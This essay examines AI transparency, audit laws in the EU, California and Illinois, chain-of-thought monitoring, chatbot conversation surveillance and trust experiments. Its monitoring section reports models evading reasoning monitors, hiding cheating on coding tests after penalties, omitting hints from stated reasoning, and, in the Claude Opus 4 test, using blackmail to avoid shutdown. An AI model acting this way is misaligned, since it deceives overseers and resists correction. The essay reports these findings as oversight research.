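In "Seeing without Knowing" (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examined the idea that people who can see inside an algorithm can hold it to account. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarises two of the assumptions Ananny and Crawford rejected: that seeing something is the same as knowing it, and that a system stays still while people look at it. Ananny and Crawford also argued that disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to fix it.

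If an employer published every number inside its hiring model, a rejected applicant could learn nothing from them, and neither could most engineers. If the employer instead told her that the model had marked her down for a two-year gap in her work history, she would understand the decision. But she couldn't change it without somewhere to appeal, and by the time she had that, the employer might have switched to a new version. Like Lazar and Nelson, Ananny and Crawford recommended looking beyond the software, which here would mean also examining the manager who chose the model and the contract under which the employer bought it.

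Murray-Rust and colleagues use David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, in which an organisation releases information, and effective transparency, in which somebody can understand and use it. Some cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that critics want these registers to serve watchdogs and oversight bodies instead of ordinary citizens, because those bodies can make more use of the details. By contrast, *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the software Canada uses to sort visa applications, finds that disclosures often suit auditors, regulators and technical experts but tell the people affected too little. Those people make up their own theories of how the system works.

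Both criticisms can be right because auditors and applicants need different things. An auditor with thousands of files could discover that the software delays applicants from one country more often than those from others, which no single applicant could see. But an applicant who is refused a visa needs the reasons for that decision and a way to challenge it.

Disclosure does sometimes reach the people affected. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, kept its workers from sharing information about the customers who set the tasks. Outsiders built Turkopticon, a tool that showed workers which customers had treated other workers badly. The information was simple, and workers could use it to turn down jobs. It meets the three conditions Murray-Rust and colleagues set for "meaningful transparency": somebody can produce it, it connects to people's lives, and it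 makes action possible.

*SoK* (2023), a review of log-based transparency tools, cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who found little evidence that transparency is an effective way of holding anyone to account. But it also reports that in countries without working accountability, transparency can help people get round corrupt official audits. The benefit of transparency seems to depend on what other means of accountability people have.

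### Checking as a ritual

If most people can't use the information, somebody can check it on their behalf. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't watch every operation or lesson, so they checked whether each organisation had procedures and records of following them, which Power called the "control of control".

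He thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation might set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, or it might change its real work to make it easier to audit. For example, a teacher might spend the evening writing lesson plans for an inspector instead of marking essays. In both cases the audit can reassure people more than the evidence justifies. When an audit fails to catch a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

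An audit can be partly ritual, as Power's subtitle *Rituals of Verification* suggests, and still catch fraud. Judging a particular set of rules requires asking what the auditors look at and what happens if they find a fault.

### Who sees what under three sets of rules

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, a website about the EU's AI Act, lists the commitments in each. The transparency chapter requires signatories to document their models. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* assigns each piece of information to one or more of three audiences: the EU's AI Office, national regulators, and firms that build the model into their own products. The firms should get their information without asking, while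 the AI Office and national regulators have to request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose.

The public is not one of the three audiences. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documents, although the AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the material used in training. "Transparency" here means something close to a technical manual for business customers. Most of the information about catastrophic dangers comes under the safety chapter, and companies send it to the AI Office. A company can sign one chapter without the other. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show another way that it met the Act's transparency rules.

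California's SB 53 is the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every developer of such models must publish a report each time it releases one. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that companies may remove details from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each removal and keep the full text for five years.

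Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's published promises enforceable, unlike the voluntary policies of earlier years. But the penalty is small for companies with revenue above $500 million, the threshold for the strictest duties. Companies also write the frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish their reasons, so a law like this would not stop one from dropping a pledge such as Anthropic's promise to pause. It may even lead cautious lawyers to advise against specific promises.

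The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against fixing particular tests in law, but not for letting companies be the only ones who check what they publish.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which makes large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a shift away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

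The table shows who gets the main kinds of information. The Illinois details follow the state Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rules | The public | Governments | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Transparency chapter | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish | Model documentation, on request | Firms that build on the model get documentation without asking |
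| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the gravest risks | Safety frameworks and reports on models | Outside evaluators test some models |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Employees who report serious dangers get legal protection |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same kinds of documents, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Incident reports, risk summaries and the redacted audit | Auditors see the unredacted documents |

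Power's description fits the Illinois audit closely. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law and to assess its internal controls. The law requires a developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set them. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model ever reached it, follow its own procedures and pass every year without the auditor measuring whether its models caused harm.

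Other parts of the Senate's text make the audit less likely to be an empty ritual. Auditors need technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, they get access to everything reasonably necessary, and their fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays them, as companies do with financial auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. The Illinois text forbids the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, but it doesn't specify whether a consulting contract would count.

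The public learns about accidents slowly. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. From 2029 the state will publish yearly summaries without naming anyone. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify as a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, so it would have to count either as harm from a catastrophic risk or as deception of the developer that clearly increased such a risk. The second category excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

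The Illinois law would also do nothing for the rejected job applicant, because it concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. (CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* gives the second figure as $1 million, apparently by mistake. A published law doesn't always reach the public intact either.)

Congress may override these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Earlier in the year, the White House opposed a Utah Republican's AI Transparency Act, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and plans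 to protect children who use their most popular chatbots. Opposition to disclosure rules is weak evidence that they work, because even useless paperwork costs money and gives opponents a reason to object.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Safety researchers can see inside some AI systems more literally, because many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. If a coding agent writes that it can't fix a program and will alter the test instead, a second model that reads this chain of thought can alert somebody. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable when reading it reliably reveals this kind of misbehaviour.

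OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and incriminating details appear there less often. In tests that pushed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that most of the evidence came from such tests, and that it had found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also judged Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

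These two findings are hard to interpret together. Astra may have drawn fewer warnings because it behaved better. But OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of such models includes reading their reasoning, and if the simulation's monitors did the same, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less. We can't tell from the number of warnings how much each explanation contributed. An evaluation that scored only the model's actions, not its written reasoning, would be more informative.

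Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), outside experts were alarmed that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before writing anything down. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning becoming harder to monitor than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

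Ananny and Crawford's warning that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it applies even when a model's explanation is easy to read. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model gave that answer.

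Power's warning about audits also applies to monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they had penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on cheating but largely stopped writing about it, much as a school might improve its lesson plans without improving its lessons. The researchers advised developers not to penalise models' reasoning in this way.

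That advice can give a company a reason to hide a model's reasoning from the public. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the full text. It argued that monitors could learn from the reasoning only if it wasn't trained for good behaviour, and that such unpolished text wasn't fit to show customers. By this argument, hiding the text from users helped keep it informative for the company's own staff. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage, an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

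### Reading users' conversations

To detect misuse, a company has to examine what users write. Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier conflict between safety and privacy. Airports introduced full-body scanners in the 2000s to make flying safer, but many passengers found them invasive. Chatbot users reveal things these scanners could not detect, such as debts, illnesses and affairs.

The rarity of dangerous conversations makes the problem worse. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations involves planning a serious crime, and a detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Roughly 99% of the flagged conversations would be innocent, and a reviewer would have to read many of them to find the dangerous ones. These numbers are invented, but any search for something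 rare has this difficulty.

Companies also have to decide what to do with flagged conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could report imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it did not report users who might harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy. The user whose depression a chatbot had made worse might have been safer if somebody had intervened, but might never have mentioned the depression if that could have led to a police visit.

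Anthropic tried to reduce the conflict with Clio, a system it described in December 2024, which looks for patterns across many conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that represent too few people.
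4. A model checks the descriptions for anything private that remains, and the analysts see only what passes.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations. Clio helped reveal a network of automated accounts producing spam to mislead search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's other detectors sometimes flagged harmless requests, including questions about the game Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such mistakes also protects users' privacy, because reviewers then have fewer innocent conversations to read.

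Critics' most technical objection to this kind of monitoring is that Clio's steps make leaks less likely but don't guarantee privacy. Urania, an alternative proposed in 2025 by a group of researchers, most of them at Google, relies on differential privacy. In its simplest form, this means adding enough randomness that any given result is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely with one person's conversations in the data as without them, where ε is a number the designers choose. If ε is 0.1, including your conversations can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, so nobody can learn much about you from it.

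The stronger guarantee relies on randomness that hides any one person's conversations, so it also hides anything only one person does. Clio's rule against small groups has a similar effect. Both systems are therefore suited to finding common or coordinated misuse, such as the spam network. Someone working alone on a biological weapon would disappear from the results for the same reason that an innocent person with a rare illness would. To catch the person working on the weapon, a company has to examine individual conversations, which brings back the problem of the 10,000 innocent ones.

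Another objection is that monitoring tends to spread to new purposes. In 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos on people's phones against known images of child abuse before the photos reached its online storage. Security researchers and civil liberties groups said governments would soon demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. Chatbot companies don't need to search anyone's phone, because they already hold most conversations on their own computers, but the same worry applies. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case unrelated to safety.

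Some critics also doubt the companies' motives. De and colleagues cite research that found companies defining privacy in ways that suited their business. The Clio summaries that reveal abuse can also show which features customers want. Users can't easily check which purpose a particular search served, though the commercial use doesn't make the safety purpose false.

### Grounds, substitute and cost

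In these disputes, transparency is most often presented as a reason for trust. Anthropic acknowledged that some people might find Clio invasive and trust the company less, and it promised to be open about the system partly for that reason. In O'Neill's view, disclosure succeeds when it moves trust in the right direction, even if that means lowering it. After reading OpenAI's report on Astra, a sensible person would trust the model's written reasoning less and perhaps the company's candour a little more. An experiment that measured only whether disclosure raised trust would count the lower trust in the model's reasoning as a failure.

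The Illinois audit is closer to a substitute for trust. Legislators would not have needed it if they had been sure that developers would keep their promises, and someone who can check a claim relies less on goodwill. But most people will read only a redacted report, if they read anything, and will have to trust the auditor who saw the full version. The audit moves their trust from the developer to someone with less to gain from a good result, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and independent.

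Transparency also has drawbacks, which affect different people. A full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, so California and Illinois allow redactions, which leave the public with less information. Users lose privacy when a company examines their conversations for misuse. This arrangement is unequal because users can see only the company's own description of how it examines what they wrote.

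Baier argued that trust in such relationships is morally sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. Users' trust in a company fails this test if the company relies on them forgetting that software scans what they type, even if the scanning prevents serious crimes. A company could check by telling users, in a short notice above the chat window, what it scans for, who may read a flagged conversation and when it would call the police, and then seeing whether they still write about their debts and illnesses.

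## Experiments and surveys: do the claims about distraction and trust hold

Two claims about cause and effect recur in arguments over AI safety: that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased hiring, and that transparency builds trust. Reading policies and forum posts can't show whether either is true, but researchers can test both by giving different texts to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers.

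### Headlines about extinction

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risks in public, quotes and disputes the editorial. Many other people made the same complaint that year, usually without evidence that attention had shifted from present risks to future ones.

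*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

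Participants then rated possible outcomes on three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Likelihood was how likely they thought it was to happen "within the next ten years", and impact was how significant they thought it would be "if it were to occur".

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and a dash means no reported result.

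| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

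Only one result in the table suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction. The third study did not replicate this result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely, at least among Americans who take online surveys. But chance alone would not often produce such a large gap between the two studies. Half the participants in the second study were British, and every participant rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap.

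The other results, if anything, point the opposite way. In the first study, reading about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because an alarming story makes the whole technology seem more dangerous. In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This result is good evidence against the simple claim that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could give every harm a 10 without choosing between them, as people must when they decide what to spend an evening campaigning on. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes and to sign a petition, which come closer to a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure compared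 with months of news. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the article's title.

### Budgets, laws and front pages

Unlike individual readers, editors, legislators and donors have to choose which issues to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention as open questions. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

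The evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order came five months after the statement on extinction risk and still covered civil rights and jobs. But at the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth was about harm to society, such as bias and election interference. In Silva and Oduro's counts of research papers, the share on ethics stayed roughly level, so safety did not grow at the expense of ethics.

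Funding also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded the League $1.33 million over three years. But spending on almost everything connected with AI rose after ChatGPT's release, so these grants do not show that talk of extinction had no effect. The League might have received more without it.

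Britain's institute is the critics' best example, since it dropped bias as a topic and kept loss of control. But ministers cited crime and national security to justify the change, so it is hard to blame the choice on fear of extinction.

A study of newspapers could test the claim more directly. Researchers could measure what share of AI stories mentioned bias in the weeks before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare newspapers that gave the statement a lot of space with those that barely covered it. If the share fell only in the newspapers that gave it a lot of space, that would be evidence of distraction.

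Some people who worry about extinction now have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, which gives them an interest in finding effective messages but no obvious reason to prefer this result.

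### Admitting to using AI

People often argue that companies should publish more because transparency builds trust. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who disclose how they use their unreleased models can "establish greater trust" than those who disclose nothing.

The best-known experiments on disclosure found the opposite effect, but in a different situation. In "The transparency dilemma" (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic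 designer 20% less.

Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. According to the journal's summary (OBHDP, 2025), it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to legitimacy, arguing that people expect human effort in work such as grading, so disclosing AI use makes the work seem less proper.

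According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), trust fell most when somebody else revealed the use of AI. The better policy therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure lowers the students' trust in the professor by 16% and exposure would lower it by 32% (the second figure is invented). Silence then lowers trust by an average of 32% multiplied by the probability of exposure, so it preserves more trust than disclosure only if that probability is below one half.

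Other studies found smaller penalties or none. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine learning experts read research summaries, and telling them that a language model had been involved raised their trust. Many supported disclosure as a professional norm, and without it they spent their effort looking for robotic phrases. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some disclosures about AI in news writing lowered readers' trust. *From AI labels to trust* found that labeling AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic but did not directly change trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the studies it reviews, including Schilke and Reimann's, used only American, Dutch and British samples.

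None of these experiments tested a company that publishes a safety report. A professor who discloses using AI is admitting to what students may see as a shortcut. Readers of Anthropic's reports already know that the company makes AI, and they learn how its models behave. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page report on Claude Opus 4, including a test in which the model tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Fortune (2025) called the disclosure transparent and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

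Schilke's explanation suggests that it might, since he thinks the penalty for revealing something bad can outweigh the credit for honesty. An experiment on this would need at least three groups. One would read the company's own account of the blackmail test, another would read the same facts in a journalist's exposé, and the third would read a report that omits them. Comparing only the first and third groups would make disclosure look like a mistake. The second group is needed because when a company doesn't disclose, someone else often finds out. An outside auditor makes that more likely, which gives a company a reason to disclose first.

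### Labels on systems that don't exist

Few people will read 120 pages, so some researchers have tested short labels instead. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a badge certifying MyJob as "trustworthy AI", with an explanation of what the badge meant.

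The badge raised trust in all three experiments. In the first, with 128 people recruited mainly through social media, it raised ratings of MyJob's competence by almost one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain badge added about 2.1 points and a badge listing the EU experts' seven requirements added about 2.6. The third used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, so it is the best guide to how the public would react. The detailed badge added only about 0.8 points there, and the effect was about the same for a system that recommends music as for one that screens job applicants.

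The badge also lowered trust in competing systems. Participants trusted a second, uncertified system less if the first was certified than if neither was. De Almeida and her colleagues had told them that the second system had no certificate. In a shop, a missing badge might mean only that nobody had applied for one.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested traffic-light labels on 100 participants in Germany and Austria. They rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants that had a green, yellow or red label, or none. Trust rose from red to green, and people rated products without a label about the same as yellow ones. A bad product would therefore be trusted more without a label than with an accurate one, and a good product less. Pfeuffer assigned the colours to the products at random and did not tell participants how the colours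 would be determined. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher followed these arbitrary labels more closely.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found instead that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. That exception may partly explain the disagreement, because de Almeida and her colleagues described an expert panel and criteria from a European Commission group, which many Europeans might find reassuring. It also means that an audit like the one in Illinois may reassure few people who have never heard of the auditor.

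These experiments show that labels can change trust, but they can't show whether the trust is deserved, because the products had no actual qualities to judge. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) comes closer because it used answers from AI search tools. In a randomised experiment with a nationally representative US sample, links and citations made people trust the answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting how confident the system was made people trust the answers less, whether its confidence was high or low. A company that wanted only to be trusted would therefore add links, which can give a false impression of openness, and leave out information about confidence, which could be useful to users.

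### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show strong support for outside checks on AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 American adults, 89% of whom supported requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Support for disclosure in principle does not show that people would read the results or feel better after reading them.

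Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe, and 30% chose the US government while 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with "the situation" to have an opinion. That phrase suggests that the question was about a particular dispute, so the answers may not describe trust in general. Excluding the people without an opinion raises the government's share to about 68%, which makes support for it look much stronger.

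Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to testing by the companies themselves or directly by the government. A question that let people choose only between a government and a company would miss that preference.

The evidence that people distrust AI companies is clearer. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The paper argues for independent certification, partly because careful companies can't otherwise distinguish themselves from those that only claim to be careful.

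Fortune (2026) suggests that talking about safety may increase the distrust. Dario Amodei keeps warning about AI's dangers, and a Gallup survey found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, a sharp rise in a year. Some effect is plausible, since Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raised concern slightly. But much else happened that year, including break-ins by AI agents, so the trend in one survey can't show how much of the rise came from the warnings.

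### One word in a question

Small changes in wording can change survey results a lot. In American surveys of the 1980s, support for spending more on "assistance to the poor" was about 40 percentage points higher than support for spending more on "welfare", although the two overlap heavily. Hoes and Gilardi realised after their first experiment that their "capability" question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions. For example, someone might reasonably think AI capable of causing a terrible pandemic but doubt that it will do so within ten years.

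"Safety" and "security" could have a similar effect. Suppose a pollster asks half of a sample, "Whom do you trust most to keep AI safe: AI companies, independent scientists or the government?" and asks the other half the same question with "secure" in place of "safe". The first version might make people think of a chatbot that upsets a teenager, and the second of foreign hackers. More people in the second half might choose the government, even if both halves had identical views about AI. A third version about "reducing the risks of AI" might bring lost jobs to mind.

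The surveys described here did not compare these words. The nearest comparison is in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which found more concern when statements mentioned "sentient" AI than AI in general. That shows people react to the adjective. But "sentient" also describes a different kind of machine, whereas officials have used "safety" and "security" for much the same work.

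A proper test would be cheap, though it would need a fairly large sample. If Verasight had split its 1,690 respondents in half, a difference of less than about five percentage points between the halves could easily have been due to chance. To test his claim that the British institute's new name matched public expectations, Peter Kyle could have shown each name to a few thousand people and asked what they thought the institute did.
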